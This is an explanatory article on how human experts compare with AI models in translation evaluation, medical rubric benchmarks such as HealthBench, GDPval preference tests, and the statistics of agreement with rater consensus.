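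The share of segments with marked errors, shown in the last column, is a weak guide to how good a reference is. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors marked in 86.2% of its segments and still came first, while the Spanish one had the smallest share and came eighth. Three raters checked each English–Chinese segment, which gave them more chances to mark something. Kim and colleagues accept that the range from 19% to 87% reflects rating practice as much as quality.

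The contest's main evaluation in 2024 used ESA and covered more languages. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human reference was in the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. A cluster is a group of entries that the ratings can't reliably separate, so this figure includes ties for first place, whereas Kim and colleagues' ranks don't allow for ties. In the other four pairs, raters put at least one system clearly above the reference. The references also varied in quality, and the organisers knew that the English–Hindi one was below standard.

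The texts may also have been too easy to separate the best entries. The organisers called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets in the subtitle of their 2025 report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025).

### The 2026 contest

For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to correct machine translations, which is called *post-editing*, instead of translating from scratch, and planned to use no human reference in many language pairs. The rankings therefore have two human entries, one translated from scratch and one post-edited.

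Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the released ratings for sixteen language pairs and 44 entries. One entry was their own set of machine-made references, meant as a substitute where no human reference existed. They had seven models translate each document and let a program choose among the results, mainly by a reference-free metric. The ranking depends on how the ESA scores are averaged:

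| Entry | Rank by average over segments | Rank by average over documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Human, post-edited | 8 | 2 |
| Machine-made references | 13 | 20 |

Raters scored each spoken document as a single segment, but a software document could contain up to 37 segments. Speech therefore counts for much more in an average over documents than in an average over segments, and people did well on speech. On the same spoken segments, the post-edited translations scored 83.4 and the machine-made references 63.9. Outside speech, the two differed by 2.2 points when averaged by segment, and the difference by document was too small to be reliable.

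People's advantage on speech may come partly from the set-up. WMT gave the systems the video and an automatic transcript that contained errors, and raters judged every translation against the video. Kanojia and colleagues' models worked from the transcript and at most a short written description of the video, so they could not use the audio to correct errors in the transcript.

First place for human translation from scratch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human entries cover only six of the sixteen language pairs and average scores differ a lot between pairs. The machine-made references scored 5.7 points below the human translations from scratch on segments that both covered. In the six pairs with human entries, those references scored between 2.7 and 9.5 points below the six strongest systems, depending on the pair. By this rough comparison, the best systems and the human translators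 performed about equally well.

An automatic judge reversed the human raters' order for the two kinds of human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that scores translations without a reference. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 over six language pairs, the best of any entry, while translations from scratch averaged 13.3 over seven. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polish, or may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the source over freer ones. The second explanation seems more likely because human raters put the translations from scratch first, although the two rankings average over different language pairs. If it is right, an automatic judge can mark down a freer translation even when it has no reference to compare it with.

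### Planting errors in the references

Kim and colleagues tested how much errors in reference translations disturb the metrics that rely on them. They took 705 English segments with post-edited translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and planted seven kinds of error in these references. The examples below assume that the clean reference is "Leeds council rejected the plan on Tuesday", translated from German.

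| Planted error | Example of a spoiled reference |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | Leeds cuoncil rejected the paln on Tuesday |
| Untranslated words | Leeds Stadtrat rejected the plan on Dienstag |
| Wrong language | El ayuntamiento de Leeds rechazó el plan el martes |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | The mayor declined to comment |
| Neighbouring sentence added | Leeds council rejected the plan on Tuesday. The mayor declined to comment |
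| Reversed meaning | Leeds council did not reject the plan on Tuesday |
| Swapped name | Hull council rejected the plan on Tuesday |

As a check that the errors were visible, native speakers compared the clean and spoiled versions of 300 segments per language. They preferred the clean version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

A metric then scored the same translation twice, once against the clean reference and once against the spoiled one. Let h_i be the translation of segment i, r_i the clean reference, r̃_i the spoiled one, and M the metric, with its sign turned if necessary so that higher is better. The *violation rate* is

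$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M(h_i,r_i) < M(h_i,\tilde r_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the spoiled reference produces the higher score and as 0 otherwise. A violation rate of 0 means the spoiled reference never produces the higher score. If the score moved up or down at random, the rate would be about 0.5. Kim and colleagues also report the average difference between the two scores.

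Three of the eight metrics are reference-free, so spoiling the reference can't affect them. The other five are chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, BERTScore, and the learned metrics UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX-24. The table gives their violation rates, averaged over the three languages.

| Metric | Swapped name | Wrong language | Reversed meaning | Average of all seven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
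| chrF | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| UniTE | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| xCOMET | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The four kinds of error not shown all have rates of 0.06 or lower. So on most errors, the metrics nearly always gave the clean reference the higher score.

The best learned metrics handled a reference in the wrong language worse than chrF did. A German translation shares few character sequences with a Spanish reference, so its chrF score falls sharply. MetricX-24 deducted an average of only 0.78 points on its 25-point scale, compared with 7.11 for a neighbouring sentence in the right language. Kim and colleagues suspect that the underlying multilingual models treat Spanish and German sentences with the same meaning as nearly equal.

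Kanojia and colleagues found a similar weakness by accident. When they used reference-free metrics to pick the best of several machine translations, 145 of the 3,277 selected translations were in the wrong language. Many were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task called for Kazakh or Belarusian. They fixed the problem by adding a penalty for the wrong language.

### Why swapping a name raised the score

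The best learned metrics, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, often miss swapped names but detect most of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects a swapped name, but their results support this for chrF and BERTScore, not for these two. On average, MetricX-24 scored the clean reference 1.18 points higher than the one with swapped names, and it scored the swapped one higher in only 23% of segments. That share rose to 30% on the segments with the fewest names to swap, where xCOMET's was 38%. These segments are the more realistic cases, since 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error have exactly one.

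chrF's result is much stranger. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and the swapped names raised them by 43 points on average. Suppose a translation reads "Leeds council rejected the plan on Tuesday" and the reference is identical. Changing "Leeds" to "Hull" in the reference can only lower the score, because fewer characters match. If the translation has the wrong name to begin with, the swap might happen to bring the reference closer to it, but that would be rare and worth only a few points. A metric that ignored names altogether would show no change.

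The way the spoiled references were made probably explains this. A program found the names in a text and a language model suggested replacements, so every other word should have stayed the same. But in the German example that Kim and colleagues print, four of the seven words in the spoiled reference don't appear in the clean one, and only one of those four is a name. The English source, which contains no name, says that a device runs for about four hours on a full charge. The clean reference means "When it is charged, I have a running time of about 4 hours", while the spoiled one means roughly "Weber charged it lasts around 4 hours". Before the swap, the spoiled sentence probably began with "Voll aufgeladen" ("fully charged"), and the program mistook "Voll" for a name.

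The names were therefore probably swapped in a different translation from the clean reference, one worded more like the translations being scored. chrF rose by 49 points where the fewest names were swapped and by 33 where the most were, which fits this explanation because each swap would remove some of the matching characters. If the swaps themselves were raising the score, more of them should have raised it further. Kim and colleagues don't give this explanation, and it rests on one printed example and this trend, but replacing names alone could hardly add 43 points.

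If this is right, the 0.98 for chrF and the 0.95 for BERTScore mostly measure which of two texts resembles the translation more. MetricX-24 and xCOMET would look better than their rates suggest, because they usually preferred the clean reference even though the other text was closer to the translation in wording.

The same doubt applies to the rankings of systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems with clean and spoiled references and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. With swapped names, 6 to 8 pairs (at most 22%) changed order under chrF, depending on the language, and 1 to 3 under MetricX-24. In *References Matter*, the study of summaries described earlier, replacing one person's reference with another's reversed 31% of the pairs under BLEU, without any planted errors. A different reference text could therefore account for the changes under chrF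 by itself. The wrong-language result doesn't have this problem, since 3 or 4 pairs changed order under MetricX-24 and at most one under chrF.

Another of their tests used naturally occurring errors. The 2024 contest has two human references for English–German, so they scored the first against the second, using only the 288 segments in which the first had no marked errors. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the second reference also had no marked errors, and 52.2 where it did. The errors may explain only part of the drop. A reference-free metric, which doesn't use the second reference, also gave the first lower scores in the segments where the second had errors (0.895 against 0.963), so those segments were probably harder to translate or to judge.

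Translators' real mistakes are also more varied than the planted ones. The seven kinds of planted mistake cover a median of 38% of the errors that raters marked in the references. Most of the rest are style errors, which raters seldom consider serious, and mistranslations that fit none of the seven kinds.

### Texts chosen because models fail on them

The WMT rankings describe average quality on the organisers' chosen texts. A model can match a person on average and still make mistakes that a competent translator would not. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from inputs that bring out such mistakes. Its first version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. About 95% are texts, and the rest include images, audio or video.

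Each input comes with a correct human translation and one or more *verification rules* stating what a translation must get right. One input, to be translated into Czech, is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman, but these nurses are men because they hold a men's record, so the rule forbids the word. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. The human translator chose a masculine word for health workers.

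A language model checks the translation against each rule, and the translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. This is much easier than judging quality in general. A model that overlooks the men's record when it translates may well overlook it again when it judges quality, but given a rule that forbids a specific word, it only has to check whether that word appears.

To get an input accepted, the contributor must write a translation that passes. The website then shows how up to ten models do on the same input, and all but two of them must fail. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that an expert could write a passing translation from the same input, and that the models' errors are noticeable and serious.

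The table shows some of the results. The pass rates and the judge's scores are for 911 text inputs, chosen mainly for their difficulty. Gemma 4 was both the rule checker and the judge. The last two columns come from 22 people who rated a sample of 317 inputs with contrastive ESA, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

| Translator | Passes all rules | Model judge without rules | People without rules | People with rules |
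|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.3% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.8% | 83.1 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The 99.1% can't be compared with the models' pass rates, because a human translation had to pass before its input could enter the benchmark. This kind of selection can make two equally good translators look unequal. Suppose a person and a model each translate the same 1,000 sentences and get 900 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person gets about 90 of the model's 100 failed sentences right. A benchmark made of those 90 sentences would give the person 100% and the model 0%. A benchmark made of the 90 or so sentences that only the model gets right would give the opposite result.

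The Last Translation Benchmark has a milder form of this selection because it allows two of the ten models to pass, which is how Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the ten, can reach 43.7%. Any test that favours texts that systems handle badly has some of the same bias.

Selection doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers also tested 19 models that contributors had never seen on the website. If their mistakes were unrelated to those of the models on the website, they should have done about as well as on ordinary text. But the best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 21%. Models evidently share many weaknesses, and the inputs are hard for models in general. The researchers couldn't run a similar check for people, because each input has only one human translation, written by the same person who wrote the rules. A second translator who hadn't seen the rules would make the comparison much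 fairer.

The people who rated the sample provide a partial check, since most of what they judged was other people's work. Without the rules, they rated the human translations only 4.4 points out of 100 higher than Gemini's, although the inputs were chosen because models fail on them. When they could see the rules, the lead grew to 22.7 points. The rules may have helped raters notice real mistakes they had missed, but they also drew attention to exactly the point that the human translator had taken care over. Zouhar and colleagues think that raters and contributors may have disagreed about how much some of these points matter.

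The model judge shows more clearly why the rules are useful. Without them, it mistakenly scored the human translations below all three language models in the table, whereas people ranked the human translations first.

The models can write the right translation in most of the cases they fail, but they rarely identify the problem by themselves. Their average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8% when the researchers put the rules into the prompt, but only to 13.0% when the models first had to write their own rules. For example, a model can easily choose a masculine word once a rule mentions that the nurses are men.

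These percentages don't measure how often such problems come up in ordinary texts. Contributors were looking for models' mistakes and still made ten translation attempts on average before they had a valid example.

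## Experts' written answers compared with models' answers

Raters can check a translation against its source text, but a doctor answering a patient's question or an accountant preparing a report has no source text and must decide what to include as well as how to word it. Researchers have compared experts with models on this kind of work by giving points for each thing a good answer should contain, or by asking people in the same profession which of two answers they prefer.

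### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and an answer either meets a criterion or doesn't. Criteria that describe a mistake carry negative points. If w_k is the number of points for criterion k, and m_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the most that an answer can earn.

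Suppose a parent asks whether a two-year-old with a fever of 39 °C needs to go to hospital. A doctor answers in three sentences and a model answers in a full page.

| Criterion | Points | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 10 | met | met |
| Advises offering plenty to drink | 6 | met | met |
| Explains how to dose a fever medicine by weight | 5 | – | met |
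| Explains that fever itself is usually harmless | 4 | – | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | – | met |

The doctor earns 16 of 25 points, or 64%. The model earns all 25 and loses 8 for the aspirin, which leaves 17, or 68%. So the model wins, even though aspirin can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in young children. With a 10-point penalty, the model would have scored 60% and lost. The doctor lost nine points for leaving out things the parent hadn't asked about, which some parents would have wanted to know, though others would have preferred the short answer.

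### Physicians who wrote and physicians who edited

OpenAI released HealthBench, a rubric-based test of answers to health questions, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a user's message that the model being tested has to answer. TechRound reports that the test has 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and that each criterion is worth up to 10 points or a penalty. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria an answer meets. Its results matched physicians' judgments about as often as different physicians' judgments matched each other.

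On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. OpenAI also had physicians produce answers under three conditions. Some wrote without help from a model, some could edit answers from September 2024 models, and others could edit answers from April 2025 models.

The unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians who edited the 2024 models' answers raised those answers' scores, but those who edited the 2025 models' answers did not. DHInsights, reporting on the same study, also describes the physicians' versions as better than the 2024 models' answers but not significantly better than the 2025 models' answers.

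The successful edits show that the rubrics can measure some of what a physician adds. If the criteria had measured only how much an answer resembled a chatbot's, editing probably wouldn't have helped. The failure to improve the newer answers is harder to interpret. The scores may have tied because the physicians found little to change, or because they cut material they thought the reader didn't need and lost as many points for the cuts as they gained for their corrections.

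There are also two possible reasons the unaided physicians came last. A draft gives physicians medical content they might have forgotten, as well as the length and layout of a typical chat answer. Comparing the three conditions can't separate the effects of the two.

### More time and better tools

In April 2026 OpenAI published a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues), with a human baseline that addresses possible concerns that the earlier physicians were rushed, lacked reference works, or answered questions outside their field. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review written for clinicians, a physician with the relevant specialty answered each task with no time limit and with access to the internet and medical databases, but without AI tools.

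The benchmark has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates, in which clinicians ask the questions. For each task, one physician wrote the conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a final round settled open points. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grades the answers. The published scores are multiplied by 100 and adjusted for answer length.

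The table combines the launch results in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* with later scores from two OpenAI reports, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). ChatGPT for Clinicians is GPT-5.4 in a workspace built for medical use, with its own clinical search.

| Answers by | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
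| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 |

Haste, missing reference works and the wrong specialty therefore can't fully explain why physicians score below the best models, though they may still matter a good deal. The two benchmarks use different conversations, rubrics and graders, so the difference between their physician scores doesn't measure the effect of the extra time. Measuring it would require physicians to answer the same questions under both conditions.

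Experts with unlimited time may also not use it all. A physician who earns a fixed fee per answer has a reason to stop once the answer is good enough, while a better-paid one might look up more guidelines. There is little evidence on how pay affects answers. The freelancers who improved on the original news summaries earned a fee, but they also had a different assignment, so it is unclear whether the fee caused the improvement.

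For 355 of the tasks, three physicians each specified the right sources. ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than the physicians who wrote answers did, even though both could search.

The benchmark is full of hard cases, and its rubrics list far more than an answer needs to be acceptable, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean they got less than half of their medicine right. ChatGPT for Clinicians scores only 59.0 on the same benchmark, although physicians who tried it before its launch rated 99.6% of its responses in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate.

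### Where the physicians lost their points

OpenMFM gives separate scores for three kinds of task, which together make up 476 of the 525.

| Kind of task | Number | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation about a patient's care | 256 | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

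Physicians trailed ChatGPT for Clinicians by 32 points on writing and documentation. These tasks make up about a quarter of the benchmark but account for 57% of the product's overall lead, when each group's gap is weighted by its number of tasks. This was the physicians' worst result, even though they write notes and letters to patients every day.

It's unlikely that the physicians simply wrote poor notes, because GPT-5.4 scored barely higher than they did on these tasks. It then gained almost 30 points when OpenAI put it into the clinical workspace. The underlying model was the same, so its medical knowledge can't have changed much. The extra points more likely came from instructions and tools that led it to include the contents that the rubrics reward. If so, a physician with a good template or a list of required contents might also have gained a lot.

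On consultations, the workspace made no visible difference, and both versions of GPT-5.4 scored about eight points higher than the physicians. This lead is better evidence that the answers really differed in content, though it is less certain than the lead on the other tasks (p = 0.025).

If anything, the choice of tasks should have favoured the physicians. About a third of the tasks come from *red teaming*, in which physicians tried to make the models fail. OpenAI also included conversations rated difficult for its own models about 3.5 times as often as they occurred among the candidates. Selecting tasks this way lowers models' scores relative to people's, as with the translation benchmark built from models' failures.

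The results from physicians' ordinary use only partly fit this. On typical conversations, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7, while on difficult ones the two were statistically tied. Both gaps are smaller than the overall lead of 15.3 points, so the lead must have been larger on the red-team tasks. Questions designed to make a model fail may also be hard for people, and the physicians designed these against earlier models than the ones OpenAI later tested.

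### Professionals' work judged in pairs

Another OpenAI study, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), compared models with professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and financial analysts. It used a preference test, which doesn't require a list of criteria. The professionals, who had 14 years of experience on average, turned examples of their own work into tasks. Each task consisted of a request, usually with files to work from, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. A task took a professional about seven hours on average, and some took weeks.

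The published comparison covers 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled products, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. But each occupation has only five tasks, too few to show whether a model matches nurses, for example.

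The best model in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached a win rate of 70.9% by December 2025, apparently also counting ties.

A rate that includes ties can exceed 50% even when neither side is better. If two equal rivals tie in a fifth of their comparisons, each wins or ties in 60%. So Claude Opus 4.1 was a little further from parity than its 47.6% suggests. Counting ties hardly matters for GPT-5.2, which lost 29.1% of its comparisons. It would have been equal to the professionals only if it had also won 29.1% and tied the remaining 41.8%.

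Disagreement among graders works in the other direction. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one of the two products is really better, that ties don't occur, and that each grader independently picks the better one with probability q. The two then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives q ≈ 0.82. A model whose work was better every time would win only 82% of comparisons, and a win rate of 70.9% would mean better work on roughly four tasks in five. This is a rough calculation, because graders also disagree when they value different things and neither has made a mistake.

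The graders may sometimes have guessed which product came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who dislikes AI might then mark the work down, and one impressed by it might mark the work up, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

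Presentation also affected the results. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the rendered pages removed them, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the professionals' early lead therefore came from formatting faults that a general instruction could reduce.

The design helps both the professionals and the models. The professional whose work is compared with the models' also wrote the request, and so knew exactly what it meant. The models benefit from receiving a complete and precise request, because working out what a client wants is a large part of many jobs. They did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context.

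The professional's product is only one possible opponent, so Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing it with stronger models over time. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside firm that tests AI models, already compares models directly with each other in its adaptation of these tasks. It rates them in Elo points, which are computed from wins and losses. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means that Astra would win about 44% of their comparisons. This result helps in choosing a model but doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

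### An unfamiliar kind of writing

OpenAI points out that physicians don't normally answer medical questions in a chat format. They talk to patients, ask follow-up questions and examine them. A physician who does this well may still write an answer with little detail when given a single message from a stranger.

The editing experiment partly answers this objection. Physicians who edited the 2025 answers didn't need to know how a chatbot writes, because the drafts already had the right form, but they still didn't raise the scores. The objection is strongest for the unaided physicians' scores, which depend on both medical judgement and practice at a particular kind of writing.

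GDPval meets it more fully, since the professionals submitted the kinds of products they make for a living. In the first results, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint files, but only 14% on plain-text tasks, where GPT-5 won 22%. This is the reverse of what we would expect if models did well mainly because tests use chat-style text. Different occupations use different formats, though, so the format may not be the cause of the difference.

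### Length and coverage

Most rubric points go to answers that include something, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them. OpenAI acknowledges this and adjusts the scores. If s is the unadjusted score and L the number of characters, the score on HealthBench Professional becomes

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the correction for length lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The correction adds points for answers shorter than 2,000 characters. It is larger on the original HealthBench, at 2.99 points per 500 characters. The 2025 comparison with physicians predates this method.

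OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different settings for wordiness. In an example from OpenMFM, a wordier setting added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points, and the formula removes 3.8 of those points. More reasoning before the answer added between 5.6 and 7.3 points, but the formula didn't cancel this gain. So models gain little on this test by padding their answers.

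The adjustment helps much less when a person writes briefly on purpose. In the fever example, the doctor lost 36 percentage points by leaving out two criteria. The omission might have saved 400 characters, which would add back 1.2 points at the rate for HealthBench Professional. Even an empty answer would gain only 5.9 points. The rate measures how much a model gains by saying more about the same content, which is usually little because the important points are already there. It therefore can't be used to judge whether a physician was right to leave something out.

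Comparing experts' written answers with models' answers requires someone to judge each answer as a whole. GDPval's graders could mark down work for being too long or for burying the important part, and they still came to prefer the model's work in most comparisons. Rubrics that reward coverage can't explain that result, although human graders may also favor work that looks thorough.

### Graders from the firm under test

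OpenAI wrote HealthBench, supplied the model that grades it and reported that its own models came first. A reviewer argued in a *Peer Review File* (2026) that a firm's models, benchmark and grader may all reflect the same idea of a good answer, even if no test question has leaked into the training data. The study under review, by Vishwanath and colleagues, tested general-purpose models against specialised medical AI tools.

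OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how physicians review responses and define ideal behaviour, and how OpenAI uses this work both to measure ChatGPT and to improve it. This may have given ChatGPT practice that the physicians who wrote answers for the human baseline lacked, just as GPT-3 lacked practice with the news references.

In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also took 100 questions that clinicians had asked while working at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and had 12 physicians rate the answers of six AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

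| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians rated the three general-purpose models above the specialised tools, and these models also scored higher on HealthBench. GPT-5.2 ranked first on HealthBench but second with the physicians. It may have a small advantage on HealthBench because OpenAI developed both, but the differences among the top three are too small to be reliable. The physicians agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, although their ratings were rarely more than one point apart.

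The reviewer accepted the three-model panel as an improvement but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. Even those ratings don't cover the comparison with people, because none of the six sets of answers came from a physician. A measure can rank systems sensibly and still rank people wrongly against them, as the word-overlap metrics did in the captioning challenge. The most useful check would be to have physicians rate other physicians' answers from HealthBench Professional alongside the models' answers, without being told who wrote them.

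Two results are evidence against simple favouritism towards OpenAI. On HealthBench Professional, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also scored above the physicians, although an OpenAI model did the grading. In the first round of GDPval, an OpenAI study graded by people, a rival's model came first. Neither result rules out a general preference for models' writing. The rubrics limit this risk, as the verification rules did for translations, because the grader only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

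### One expert or several

All of these studies compare the model's answer with one person's answer. But hospitals and law firms often have a second person check important work, and a specialist who is unsure can ask a colleague. The rubrics of HealthBench Professional draw on at least three physicians, so a physician answering alone loses points for not thinking of something the others did.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a physician's answer meets any given criterion with a probability of 0.44, about the physicians' average score, and that different physicians' omissions are unrelated. The chance that at least one of n physicians covers the criterion is

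$$1 - (1 - 0.44)^n$$

which is 69% for two physicians and 82% for three. Even two of them would then beat GPT-6 Astra's 64.7. Real teams would gain less. Physicians tend to overlook the same things, a combined answer would be longer, and it would also contain everyone's mistakes unless someone removed them. Models can pool their work as well. The launch scores on HealthBench Professional average eight answers per task instead of combining the best parts of each.

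The fair comparison depends on the purpose of the test. Many patients get only one doctor's opinion, so a single specialist with time to look things up is a higher standard than what they usually get. A hospital that wants to replace a panel of specialists with a model needs to compare the model with the panel.

The closest thing to a team in these studies is a physician with a model's draft. In September 2024 this combination did better than the physician or the model alone, but by April 2025 it did no better than the model. A second physician might help more than a draft, because a colleague can question a decision as well as supply missing content.

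## Why a model can agree with the human consensus more than a person does

Pooling improves ratings as well as answers. If four people rate an answer, one rater's bad mood or odd taste has little effect on the average. Researchers therefore often test model judges against a *consensus rating*, the mean or majority of several people's ratings. But when they compare one person's ratings with that consensus, the person's moods and tastes aren't averaged out. A model can therefore agree with the consensus more than any one person does, even if it judges the answers less well than the group.

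### Shared judgment and personal noise

Suppose Carla, Dev and two other people rate a large number of answers. Each rating x is the sum of a part t that all raters share and some personal noise e:

$$x = t + e$$

Both t and e have a variance of 1, and one rater's noise is unrelated to anyone else's. Two people's ratings have only t in common, so their covariance is 1. Each person's ratings have a variance of 2, which gives a correlation of

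$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.50$$

Averaging three people's ratings leaves t unchanged but cuts the variance of the noise to 1/3. Carla's correlation with the mean of the other three is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times \tfrac{4}{3}}} = 0.61$$

Now suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with the shared part, and its errors are unrelated to the people's noise. The mean of three people's scores correlates with the shared part at 1/√(4/3) = 0.87, so the model's scores correlate with that mean at 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.69.

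| Ratings by | Correlation with the shared part | With one other person | With the mean of three other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Mean of three people | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The model does better than a single person in every column. The lead is real, because the model also follows the shared part of people's answers more closely than one person does. But three people together still do better than the model.

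A model can agree with people's labels more often than people agree with each other. Suppose 75% of people would call a comment rude and 25% would not. Two people picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while a model that always answers "rude" agrees with a random person 75% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with two simulated annotators who labelled items yes or no with some randomness. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16 (kappa is an agreement coefficient on the same scale as alpha), while the model agreed with them at 0.35.

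The model stayed ahead in many variations, including some in which one annotator said yes more readily than the other. It fell behind when the annotators relied heavily on information it didn't have. Richie and colleagues also cite Boguslav and Cohen's 2017 review, which found 20 real systems that scored above human-human agreement.

### The two formulas behind the effect

The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average. If r is the correlation between two single raters, the mean of n raters has a reliability of

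$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.50, three raters have a reliability of 1.5/2 = 0.75. The *attenuation formula*, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, describes how noise lowers a correlation. If two sets of scores have reliabilities R_x and R_y, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_x\,R_y}$$

where r_true is the correlation they would have without noise. Carla and the other three people measure the same shared part, so r_true is 1 and the observed correlation is √(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61, as before.

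The formulas give two yardsticks for a model. A single person reaches √(r × R_n), which is 0.61 in the example. A model that followed the shared part perfectly would reach √R_n, or 0.87. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports estimates of both, the first by leaving out each rater in turn and the second from the reliability of the mean rating. A model that scores between the two agrees with the consensus more than a typical person does but can still improve.

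The example model is equivalent to a little less than two raters. The square of its correlation with the shared part is 0.64, and R_n reaches 0.64 at n = 1.8.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the raters into two halves, correlating the halves' averages, and applying the Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2. *SCRIBE* (2026) compares this method with one based on the variance of the ratings, and the resulting ceilings differ by at most 0.005.

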